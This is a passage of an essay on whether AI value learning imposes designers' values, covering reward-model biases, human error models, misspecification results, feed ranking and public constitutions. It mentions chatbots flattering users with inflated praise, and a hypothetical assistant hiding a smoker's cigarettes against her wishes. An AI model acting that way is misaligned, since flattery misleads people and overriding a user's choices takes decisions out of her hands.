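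For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so people would on average get no more than 40 per cent of the benefit they could have had. Some methods come close to this limit. The usual method can do far worse when the company requires the trained model to stay near the original, as companies normally do. These are worst cases, and results for real populations may be better. Still, the choice of training method affects how badly the model could fail its users, even when a researcher makes that choice for convenience.

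### Values that nobody chose

Other researchers examine finished models to see whose opinions they resemble. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback moved language models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people, and away from those of older and religious people.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) studied reward models directly and got a different answer. It compared the scores of seven openly available models, most of them fairly old, with answers from 60 groups of Americans to 493 survey questions. The scores best matched the answers of Southerners with less formal education. How closely a model matched the public as a whole depended mainly on which model it was, but the models ranked the groups in a broadly similar order, with an average correlation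 of 0.67. Instructions to take a particular group's point of view didn't reliably change the models' leanings.

The two results are compatible, since chatbots and reward models differ and the researchers used different examples of each. But they make it hard to believe that these models simply reproduce their designers' politics. Most AI researchers are not Southerners who left school early, and it seems unlikely that seven teams each decided to favour such people. The models' resemblance to this group probably comes from the training data or some quirk of the method.

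Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced one such leaning to the language model that a reward model is built on. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and training it further on human comparisons. The researchers compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same human preferences, one built on Meta's Llama and the other on Google's Gemma, both popular starting points. When both scored every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

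Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and about 77,000 human comparisons. The gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training but never closed. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together, and even that wasn't enough when the team used a third starting point, Qwen.

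One-word answers are a crude measure of values, and a chatbot's advice about a career or a marriage depends on much else. But if human comparisons don't settle a question, the reward model will probably rely on what it learned beforehand. For example, a system might judge a man who left a good job to live near his parents more favorably if its developers had started from Gemma, which they may have chosen because it ran well on their computers.

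The objection as critics usually state it has trouble with values that nobody chose, because there is nobody to accuse of imposing them. But a person whom a system misjudges is no better off because the misjudgment was accidental, and a designer who holds a value can at least be asked to defend it. Such values also stop being unchosen once people know about them. A developer who has read Christian and colleagues and still picks Llama is choosing its leanings along with its performance, even if she would have preferred a model without any.

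### A separate model for each person

Russell answered the question of whose values go into the machine by proposing a separate model for each person. This deals well with some of the difficulties above. A system that modeled each student separately could tell the poorer ones about Pell Grants without telling the richer ones, and it would not need a mythical user. Gölz and colleagues support him, noting that a system that saw the same person make each comparison many times could recover her utilities up to a constant and choose what was best for her.

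That result assumes that the person's errors follow the noisy-rationality formula. Suppose Ruth and Tom use a chatbot to discuss their work, and both choose praise over candour 80 per cent of the time. Ruth is a novelist who knows that the praise is inflated but finds that it keeps her writing. Tom believes the praise and is about to put his savings into his plan. If the designer assumes that everyone is noisily rational with β = 1, the model of each person will assign praise a value of 1.39, and the chatbot will praise them both, which suits Ruth but may cost Tom his savings.

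The designer might assume instead that people approve of praise by reflex 70 per cent of the time, whatever they want, and choose freely otherwise. The arithmetic is then the same as for the smoker with a compulsion. Each model will assign praise a value of −0.69, and the chatbot will be candid with both Tom and Ruth, which helps Tom but takes away something Ruth values. Even though each has a separate model, one of them will get the wrong treatment as long as the models share a theory of error.

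The theory of error could also vary from person to person. Ruth and Tom gave identical ratings, so the system would need other evidence to tell which theory fits whom. It might ask them whether they think their work is as good as the chatbot said, and their answers would separate Ruth from Tom. But the designer must first have decided that a false belief about one's own work is a reason to disregard approval, and that decision applies to everybody.

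Or people could choose for themselves. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users in every culture, and promised a choice of several. If Ruth picks an encouraging personality, she has judged for herself that praise is good for her. This reduces the designer's power, and is perhaps the best thing about Russell's proposal. Choosing helps Tom less, because he may pick the same personality after mistaking its praise for honest assessment. OpenAI also offered users this control only "to the extent that it is safe and feasible", and the company decides what that extent is.

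If developers built everyone's personal model on the same language model, all of the personal models would start with its leanings. In the experiments of Christian and colleagues, it took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce such leanings. A user who compared ten pairs of answers a day would need 27 years to make that many. Better methods may need far fewer, but a new user's "own" model will probably depend a good deal on other people's data for a long time.

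A shared theory of error also affects how a machine settles conflicts between people, which Russell would do by adding up their utilities. Suppose Priya and Sam share a household assistant that orders their dinner. When ordering alone, Priya picks a vegetarian meal 95 per cent of the time, while Sam picks meat 80 per cent of the time. With β = 1 for both, the vegetarian meal is worth ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to her and meat is worth 1.39 to him, so the assistant orders vegetarian. But Priya may choose more consistently because she clicks more carefully than Sam, not because she cares more. If her β is 3, the vegetarian meal is worth only 0.98 to her, and the assistant should order meat. Both values of β fit her choices equally well, so whoever sets β for the two of them determines which meal the assistant orders.

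## Is value learning value specification under another name?

If whoever sets β for Priya and Sam determines what they eat, we can ask how much the assistant has learned about them. A critic may suspect that builders still specify the system's goals directly, but in two steps, first writing an assumption about human error and then having a computer combine it with some data to produce the goals.

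Rohin Shah's description of value learning supports the critic's case. *What is ambitious value learning?* presents it as a proposed solution to the "specification problem", the problem of defining the behaviour we want from an AI system, with the definition coming from data.

One of his readers argues that telling a machine to learn human values "from what people have done" takes a long instruction. A defender of this plan might say that the instruction can be short because the data supply the complexity of human values. The reader answers that somebody still has to tell the machine what counts as a person, what to do when a person contradicts herself, and how to interpret her brain activity. The machine can't look these things up, so builders must settle them or "specify a way to specify them", and they can go wrong either way.

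### A teapot and a football match

Armstrong makes a similar case in *Learning values, or defining them?*, which compares asking whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars with asking who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Nobody has searched the solar system closely enough to be certain about the teapot, but we still think the question has an answer, because a probe at any given spot would either have found a teapot there or not.

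We already know everything relevant about the match. Argentina won 2–1, but Diego Maradona scored their first goal with his hand, which the rules forbid. The referee allowed it, and FIFA put Argentina through to the semi-final. Argentina won if winning means getting the official result, but nobody won if it means scoring more legal goals, because each team scored one. Even an all-knowing machine couldn't tell us who really won until we told it what we meant by winning.

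Armstrong thinks researchers who write about value learning often assume that people have a true reward function R and offer a procedure P for finding it. In most cases, he argues, they have only defined human values as whatever P produces. To claim more, they would have to show that R exists independently of P, which is much harder than proposing a procedure.

Armstrong argues that the distinction affects what researchers do when P gives a strange result, even though the machine runs P in either case. Someone who believes in R will try to make P converge on it, while someone who treats P as a definition will ask whether the definition is a good one. For example, if we define victory by the official result, we should ask whether it matters for our purposes that a referee could conceal a foul. It may not matter to a bookmaker, but it would to a historian comparing the two teams. Armstrong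 says he found some of the problems with value-learning algorithms by thinking of P as a definition.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes a related point about a method that assumes a form of noisy rationality. Any policy that gives every action some chance fits this assumption under some reward function, so the method always has an answer to return. If the person isn't noisily rational, the answer is still well defined but "need not equal the agent's structural reward", the reward function that produced the person's choices. The smoker's record yields +1.39 whether or not she has a compulsion, so a designer who had assumed the wrong model could not tell from the number.

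Armstrong adds that even if a true R exists, as realists believe, thinking about it is misleading until someone defines it satisfactorily, because it is very hard to converge on something undefined. This seems too strong. Physicists improved their thermometers for nearly two centuries before they had a satisfactory definition of temperature, partly by checking whether different instruments agreed. Designers can do the same where different kinds of evidence about a person agree. For example, the remark about paying what she owed, made by the shopper who added up her bill wrongly, agrees with her taking the £10 back. What she wanted is more like the teapot than the match. The method fails for the smoker, because her morning statements and evening purchases disagree.

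### Writing a rule and writing a result

Even if Armstrong is right that P defines values, whoever writes P doesn't necessarily choose those values, just as whoever drafts an electoral law doesn't choose the president. Under a law that gives the office to the candidate with the most votes, a socialist can win one year and a conservative the next, and the drafters can't know in advance who will win.

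The choice of law can still decide an election. Suppose 40 per cent of voters support Adams, 35 per cent Brown and 25 per cent Clark, and Clark's supporters all prefer Brown to Adams. Adams wins if the law elects whoever gets the most votes, but Brown wins a run-off by 60 per cent to 40. Officials who chose between these laws after counting the votes would therefore be choosing the president. If 55 per cent had supported Adams, she would have won under either law. A law that allowed only Adams to stand would decide the result whatever the voters preferred.

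Two comparisons can test a value learner. Varying the data while holding the assumption about human error fixed shows whether people's behavior changes the system's conclusions. Varying the assumption while holding the data fixed shows how much those conclusions depend on the designer. If the conclusions never change with the data, the system is doing value specification, even if its builders call it value learning.

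### Applying the test to the smoker

Let s be the share of evenings on which the woman smokes. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, smoking is worth ln(s/(1 − s)) to her, which is positive whenever she smokes on more than half of evenings. If a compulsion makes her smoke on 70 per cent of evenings, she smokes on a share (s − 0.7)/0.3 of the others. She then prefers smoking only if that share is above half, which means s must exceed 0.85.

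| Evenings on which she smokes | Value of smoking under noisy rationality | Value of smoking with a 70% compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.41 | model cannot fit |
| 75% | +1.10 | −1.61 |
| 80% | +1.39 | −0.69 |
| 85% | +1.73 | 0 |
| 90% | +2.20 | +0.69 |
| 95% | +2.94 | +1.61 |

With the compulsion fixed at 70 per cent, the two models disagree about the sign of her preference only when she smokes on between 70 and 85 per cent of evenings. Above 85 per cent, both models imply that she prefers smoking. Below 70 per cent, her record refutes the compulsion model, which predicts that she smokes on at least 70 per cent of evenings. If she smokes on 95 per cent of evenings, a designer who assumes the compulsion must still conclude that she likes smoking, even if he disapproves, so he is learning her preference in the ordinary sense. At 80 per cent, however, his assumption about compulsion determines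 the sign, and her record affects only the strength of the inferred preference.

The data lose this power if the designer may refit the compulsion. Suppose a woman smokes on 95 per cent of evenings, and he assumes that a compulsion makes her smoke on 92 per cent of evenings. She would then smoke on 0.03/0.08, or 37.5 per cent, of her free evenings, and smoking would be worth −0.51 to her. He can get a negative value in this way for any smoking rate above a half.

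For lower rates, the designer can reverse the sign of the value he infers for smoking by assuming that something stops her from smoking. If she smokes on 30 per cent of evenings and he assumes that dread of her landlord stops her on another 60 per cent, then she smokes on three-quarters of the remaining evenings, and he infers that smoking is worth +1.10 to her. If he can change such assumptions freely, he cannot tell from any record of her behaviour whether she prefers smoking.

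Designers do revise their assumptions, and Armstrong expects them to keep adding new ones as their systems fail. Revision is harmless when evidence independent of the designer's opinion, such as a till receipt, exposes the failure. But a programmer who is sure that nobody really wants to smoke may raise the compulsion rate until the assistant hides a woman's cigarettes. He has then specified the value himself, and the system has learned nothing from her record. Another programmer could keep the rate fixed and learn something about her from the same software. Whether a system is a value learner therefore depends partly on how its designers use it.

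A simple assumption can leave much for the system to learn from data. In the discussion below Shah's essay, a reader suggests that a system first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn those values only from lives that go that way. Shah points out that this builds in a theory of mistakes, in which anything people do might be a mistake except what they say about how they want their lives to go.

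People would describe very different lives, so the system's conclusions would vary widely from person to person. But the reader concedes that he is almost certainly mistaken about how he wants his own life to go. Shah replies that the system might still get close enough to produce a great future. He assumes there is a best theory of mistakes, though it needn't be independent of our judgment. Another participant expects that we will always worry about making mistakes by a standard we can't properly describe.

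### When the model of people is slightly wrong

The two models of the smoker differ a lot. A designer might hope to have a nearly correct model of people and infer a nearly correct reward function from it. If small errors in the model caused only small errors in the result, the designer's choice among several reasonable models wouldn't matter much.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that this hope can fail. They consider people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. They prove that, for any assumed model and any set of recorded choices, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose real reward function is far from the one the learner infers. They think such people are unlikely to exist, because the person in the proof departs from the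 model at exactly the choices the learner happened to record.

They also prove a more encouraging result. Let θ* stand for the numbers that define a person's real reward function, θ for those the learner infers, and D for how far her behaviour diverges from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations she meets. Then, averaging over the data the learner might see,

squared distance between θ and θ* ≤ (2/c) × D.

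Making a model half as wrong therefore halves the limit on its error. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, each further increase in an option's reward must add less to the logarithm of the probability of choosing it. Hong and colleagues checked that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

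A compulsion can also violate the condition. Suppose a compulsion accounts for 70 per cent of the smoker's evenings, and the value of smoking to her rises from −3 to −2 and then to −1. Her overall chance of smoking rises from 71.4 per cent to 73.6 per cent and then to 78.1 per cent. The logarithm of that chance rises by 0.03 and then by 0.06, but the condition requires the second rise to be smaller. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about a person whose behaviour fits the compulsion model.

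Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. The learner's estimates improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more accurate, and small errors in the model never led to terrible estimates.

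This is good evidence that better models help when there is a right answer to find. The pad, like the teapot, has a position, so the researchers could measure how wrong each estimate was. They could also build an accurate model of the players' errors because they knew what the players were trying to do. But nobody can build such a model of the smoker without first deciding what she is trying to do.

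Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object to how Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions. If smoking is worth +0.01 to a woman and the learner infers −0.01, the two values are very close, but an assistant acting on one would do the opposite of an assistant acting on the other. Skalse and Abate use a measure that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also drop Hong and colleagues' simplifying assumption that only one reward function fits the data best.

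By their measure, getting β wrong does no harm. β seems to describe how rational a person is, but a wrong β only multiplies all her values by the same positive number, so she still prefers the same things. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a wrong β as a change of scale, but finds that when the amount of randomness matters as well as the order of preference, the loss grows with the square of the mismatch. Scale also matters when a system compares people, as it did for Priya and Sam.

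Other errors do much more damage. Skalse and Abate show that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how heavily a person discounts future rewards, or about how the world responds to her actions, the reward function it infers may be nearly unrelated to hers. The reason lies in bonuses that cancel out. Suppose a learner assumes that a man counts a reward one step away at 0.90 of its value now. It could add to his reward function a bonus of 900 for entering a café and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. Together they come to

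900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0,

so the altered function explains his behaviour as well as the original did. But if he really counts the later reward at 0.91 of its value, each visit comes to 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10. If cafés are actually worth 1 or 2 to him, this meaningless addition outweighs anything the learner found out about him.

The theorem concerns what a learner could infer, not what it usually infers. Learners use some rule to choose among the reward functions that fit. As Rawat and Rust recount, Ng and Russell originally proposed choosing one under which the person's behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. Skalse and Abate think restricting the candidates might avoid some of the worst cases, but warn that the restriction mustn't exclude the true reward function. The designer would have to assume that the true function is among the remaining candidates.

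In earlier simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that a person was noisily rational harmed the learner's conclusions far more than the person's irrationality itself did. One simulated traveller was so short-sighted that it headed for a nearby reward without seeing a better one farther off. A learner that assumed noisy rationality took this as evidence that the nearby reward was almost as good as the farther one.

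Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's decision may look like a mistake because the hospital's data omit something the doctor could see. They look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the decisions optimal. If a small change is enough, it seems reasonable to suspect a gap in the record before blaming the doctor. The designer is then making a charitable assumption, but a fuller record could confirm or refute it.

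People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model human error assumed a fixed policy. A smoker might cut down from 90 per cent of evenings to 70 per cent over a year. A learner that assumes a fixed policy may infer only an average rate of 80 per cent and miss the decline, which could be the best evidence that she wants to stop.

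### Changing people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer so that their answers would fit a model. Researchers usually look for a better model when people don't behave as predicted. The participants compared short routes in a delivery game, where the driver loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination.

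The usual model assumes that people prefer the route that scores more points within the clip they see. A rival model assumes that they prefer the route that involves better decisions. Suppose each move loses a point and each coin gains one, and two drivers start from the same square and make three moves each. One collects three coins but ends up three squares farther from the destination, while the other gets three squares closer and collects nothing. The coin collector scores 0 and the other driver −3, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the coin collector's route. But he now needs six more moves than the other driver to reach the destination, which leaves him three points worse off overall, so the rival model predicts that people will prefer the other driver's route.

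When the researchers displayed scores beside each route, the 39 people who saw points and the 43 who saw a measure of decision quality followed the corresponding model more closely than the 42 who saw neither. Training people in one of the models, with ten people in each group, also made them follow it more closely. In a new game after the training, only those trained to count points still followed their model more closely than untrained people did. The researchers suspect that the other trained group was tired from learning a harder calculation.

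Changing only the question had weaker effects. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, only the question about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to promote another model moved people significantly towards the decision-quality model instead.

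Better conformity usually helped the system learn the game's scoring, but the system learned comparatively poorly from one group's answers after that group had trained in counting points.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences. This is plausible in their experiment, because they had taught everyone the scoring beforehand and could compare what the system learned with that scoring. Election officials likewise have to tell voters whether to rank the candidates or mark one with a cross, but they can do so without telling them whom to support.

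The choice of question would matter more outside the game. The smoker might choose the evening with cigarettes if an assistant asked which had better immediate outcomes, but the evening without them if it asked which reflected better decision-making. Both answers could be honest, so whoever chose the question would have chosen between her wishes. Holding the assumption fixed and varying the data would then be a misleading test, because the designer would have used the assumption to shape the data.

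### What users click and what they say they want

Social media companies have run something close to value learning on a vast scale. Their ranking systems predict what each user will engage with, for instance by replying or lingering, and the companies assume that engagement is a sign of what the user wants to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested that assumption on 806 Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking system would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, they asked whether the user wanted to see others like it.

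The ranked tweets contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and left users feeling worse about those opponents. Users didn't prefer the political tweets the system picked for them. Yet experiments at Twitter had found that the ranked feed led people to spend more time on the platform.

Milli and colleagues also assembled a third feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's existing views. All three feeds were for the same users, but the designer's assumption about which evidence reveals a preference changed between the engagement feed and the survey feed.

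The results don't show that the survey answers are right. Milli and colleagues suggest that people engage automatically but answer surveys more reflectively. They acknowledge that economists often trust behaviour more, because stated preferences may not predict what people do and respondents may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Someone who says in a survey that he wants fewer angry tweets but reads them for an hour every evening presents a designer with the same problem as the smoker.

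Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the platform again under its new name, using data from 715 Americans in late 2024. They compared users' self-reported values with those expressed in the posts they saw, using 19 basic values such as caring and tradition. Users' stated values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking system promoted from among those posts.

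Epstein and colleagues explain this by saying that X gives great weight to replies, and that people often reply to posts to object to them. Users' likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies did so less well. The researchers cite documents from 2023 showing that the platform could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

Suppose a user has a 40 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph, a 10 per cent chance of liking an infuriating post, and a 2 per cent chance of replying to that post. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, and we ignore other signals, the photograph scores 0.4 and the infuriating post scores 0.1 + 0.02 × 27 = 0.64, so the user sees the infuriating post first.

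Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. But the explanation illustrates how a system can learn a lot about each user and still make a similar mistake about all of them. The weight doesn't specify what anyone should see, since users who reply to different posts get different feeds, but it does make the system treat objections as requests for more. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, so the effect seems to have been uneven, though X needn't have intended that.

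### Leaving the choice to a wiser judge

Some writers have tried to keep programmers' values out by having a very capable machine work out what people would want if they were in a better position to judge. The programmers would then not decide which choices are mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls his version coherent extrapolated volition. Nick Bostrom, who calls the general strategy indirect normativity, reasons in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that such a machine would probably be right more often than we are, so we should leave as much of the thinking to it as we can.

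Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates the idea with a friend who asks you for orange juice. You find only lemonade in the refrigerator, so you bring that, because you think your friend would want it if they could see inside. Yudkowsky would extend this to what a person would want if she knew more, had considered more arguments, understood herself better and, to some degree, had more self-control.

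The proposal is partly meant to avoid fixing one generation's values forever. If the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence, they might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. Telling it to extrapolate their wishes instead might have left room for them to change their minds.

Arbital also describes a programmer who reasons that whatever he does will be his own choice, so he may as well declare himself God-Emperor of Earth. Arbital's answer is that he would be acting like a jerk, and should look for the option that is "minimally jerky". This is a good answer to the claim that all value learner designs impose the designer's values equally. A programmer who delegates to people's extrapolated wishes leaves much more for them to decide than one who writes down his own wishes, and he can't easily rig a result he can't foresee.

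The designer still has to decide whose wishes the machine should extrapolate and which arguments it should let those people hear. Arbital would exclude arguments that merely hack the brain, as a rotating pattern of pixels might, and would use conditions we ourselves endorse to identify them. But people may endorse different conditions before and after hearing an argument, so somebody has to decide which endorsement counts.

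The same difficulty arises within one person. Arbital concedes that adding self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. If the machine gives the smoker more self-control, it will probably conclude that she would stop, because the phrase usually means letting a resolution to quit override a craving. If it makes her more at ease with her own pleasures, she may drop a resolution she made only to please her doctor. A programmer who includes self-control in the terms but not ease with pleasure has probably chosen the assistant that hides her cigarettes, even if he has never thought about smoking.

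## Would stating the assumptions openly answer the objection?

A programmer who builds self-control into people's extrapolated wishes could at least tell them so. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev want economists to state the values behind their judgments of welfare, and a company that makes assistants could do the same. Its manual might say, "If you smoke on most evenings but have told us you want to stop, we treat the smoking as a compulsion," and nobody could then accuse the company of hiding that assumption.

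The smoker may want more than a sentence in a manual, though. She could demand that the company state the assumption openly, justify it to her with reasons she could accept, or give her the power to change it. Stating it openly doesn't meet the other two demands. A landlord who posts a notice saying he will enter any flat he considers untidy is being open, but the notice doesn't give him the right to enter.

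### Claims that mix facts with values

Scientists who study well-being face a problem like the designer's, because they can't measure it without a view of what it is. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls their findings mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (Prudential judgments are about what is good for a person.) One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers can simply time a commute, but to measure well-being they must decide whether it consists in feeling good, being satisfied with one's life or functioning well.

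The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could avoid such judgments by reporting how far something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. Alexandrova takes this to mean making conditional claims, such as "If well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes reduce it." She objects that somebody still has to choose which standards to study, and that smaller value judgments recur throughout the research. Conditional claims help the designer of a value learner even less. The designer can accept "If her morning wish is the one that counts, she smokes against her preferences" without deciding whether that wish counts, but an assistant that hides the cigarettes is acting as if it does.

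Alexandrova would keep mixed claims and guard against two dangers, imposition and inattention. Imposition occurs when scientists adopt a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Inattention occurs when scientists don't notice that they have made a value judgment, as in a UK Treasury economist's remark, which she reports, that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" An engineer who uses a single β for everyone because the textbook does is inattentive in the same way.

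She proposes three rules. Scientists should disclose the value judgments in their measures and acknowledge the alternatives. They should check whether their finding holds under each of the competing values. If it doesn't, they should put the choice of values to the people concerned. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?* she adds that the legitimacy of the science depends on making such judgments openly and inclusively, not on getting well-being "right".

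### Scrolling past midnight

Suppose a designer writes, "Users who scroll past midnight are acting against their preferences," and the company uses this assumption to decide when its app shuts off. For a user who set herself a bedtime and still stands by it, the sentence may simply describe her psychology. But another user wants to be asleep at eleven, wants to scroll at half past twelve, and wishes at seven in the morning that she had slept. Saying that she acted against her preferences requires a judgment about which of those wishes counts.

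Under the first rule, the designer has to state that judgment openly. A more honest version would be: "We assume that what users say the next morning shows what they preferred the night before." In the original sentence, the designer also assumed that midnight is late for everybody, including a nurse whose shift ends at eleven. Users can object to either assumption once they see it, whereas the original wording looked like a research finding.

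To make the comparison the second rule calls for, the company might ask 1,000 users who scrolled past midnight whether they had planned to stop earlier, whether they enjoyed scrolling less than they would have enjoyed going to bed, and whether they regretted it in the morning. If 300 answer yes to all three questions, 250 answer no to all three, and 450 give a mixture, then the designer's sentence is true of 300 users and false of 250 by all three standards. For the other 450, whether it is true depends on which standard is used.

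Alexandrova says that when a finding holds on every standard, scientists get "objectivity on the cheap" and can stop there. But findings often depend on the standard used. She cites a 2010 paper by Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that a high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional well-being. A government that wants to know whether economic growth makes people better off will get a different answer depending on which of the two it measures.

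The third rule applies to the 450. Alexandrova would bring together scholars who study well-being, researchers who measure it, officials who will use the results, and a representative sample of the people affected. For the app, that means philosophers or psychologists, engineers, managers and users, including the nurse. The managers' bonuses may depend on how long people scroll, so the organisers would need what Alexandrova calls checks on power imbalances.

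### What a user can do with a disclosure

Philosophers of science have debated what to do with disclosed values since many of them gave up the value-free ideal, which held that scientists should keep moral and political values out of their assessment of evidence. Richard Rudner argued against the ideal in 1953 on the grounds that scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

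*Managing Values in Science* (Winsberg, 2024) reviews proposals for handling the values that remain. In one, scientists disclose enough for readers to replace values they reject with their own and work out what they would have concluded. In others, the public or its representatives tell scientists which values to use. Winsberg thinks these proposals fail in practice because nobody can state the relevant values in a form that others can use. "We care about safety" is useless until someone specifies how much of everything else to give up for it. Scientists may not know exactly how they weigh their own values either, because their values and their beliefs about the evidence jointly shape their decisions.

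He imagines asking an expert on trucks whether you can cross the road before one arrives. She says yes, and discloses that she used the Acme speed detector and would have said no with the Vandelay model. You learn almost nothing from this disclosure unless you know about speed detectors. Knowing how she weighs your life against getting across would help much more.

"We set β at 1" is a disclosure like Acme's. Few users could tell from it what the assistant will do to them, and most of those who could are engineers. Even "we assume that a compulsion accounts for 70 per cent of your evenings" would mislead a smoker who didn't know that the model infers a wish to stop only if she smokes on fewer than 85 per cent of them.

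Inspecting the finished system won't reliably reveal the designer's values. Winsberg points out that we can infer someone's preferences from a decision only if we also know her beliefs and how she combines the two. A designer whose assistant hides cigarettes may disapprove of smoking, or may have no objection to it but believe that most smokers want to quit. So anyone who tries to infer the designer's values from the design has the same problem as the value learner. This weakens Armstrong and Mindermann's suggestion that a decomposition reveals the background of whoever made it.

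But designers of value learners have an advantage over the truck expert, because their systems can redo the calculation under different assumptions. The company could run the smoker's record through both models and tell her the results in terms she could understand without knowing the mathematics: "Your assistant will keep cigarettes in the house if we assume you have no compulsion to smoke, and hide them if we assume you do."

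The method works for one or two assumptions. Twenty assumptions with two settings each would give over a million versions of the assistant, so the designer would have to choose which comparisons to show her. Some important choices look too dull to mention. Winsberg describes a South African model of minimum alcohol pricing that sorted drinkers into five groups by wealth. Ten groups could have shown whether the policy took money from the poorest tenth and benefited the tenth just above them. A reader who cared about that could ask about the number of groups only if she already knew it mattered.

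### Principles for people who disagree

A user who understands an assumption may still reject the values behind it. Iason Gabriel addressed this difficulty in a 2020 paper on AI and values, which *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) summarises. He argues that the task of alignment is to find principles for AI that "are widely held to be fair", through a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People who dislike the resulting principles may still accept them because the process was fair.

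This is a promising way to meet the demand for justification, since the company would need only a procedure that an atheist and a believer both regard as fair, even if they still disagree about fasting. The argument is strongest where everybody has to live with one result. If a town can have only one speed limit, a driver who loses a fair vote on it has a good reason to obey the limit.

The smoker's assistant can treat her differently from her neighbour, whereas a speed limit has to be the same for everyone. If a fair vote of all users decided that assistants should hide cigarettes, a woman who smokes contentedly could reasonably ask why other people got to vote on hers. Atheists and believers might more easily agree on a principle about who decides, for example that each person chooses which of her own wishes her assistant should serve. That principle would be enough for the contented smoker,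 but it doesn't help a smoker who hasn't decided between her morning and evening wishes. A fair procedure for resolving disputes between people doesn't show how to resolve that conflict either.

### Asking the public

Huang and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, tried such a procedure on a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a list of written principles such as "Choose the response that is least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters. Huang's team set out to have the public write one.

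They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants proposed principles for the chatbot's behaviour and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

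Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The team then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

A statement scores 0 if everyone in one group accepts it and everyone in the other rejects it, however large the first group is. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 and they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A principle that 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other accepted would have scored 0.72 and just missed it.

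About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories the team tested. So public input can change a model without making it less capable, at least on these measures.

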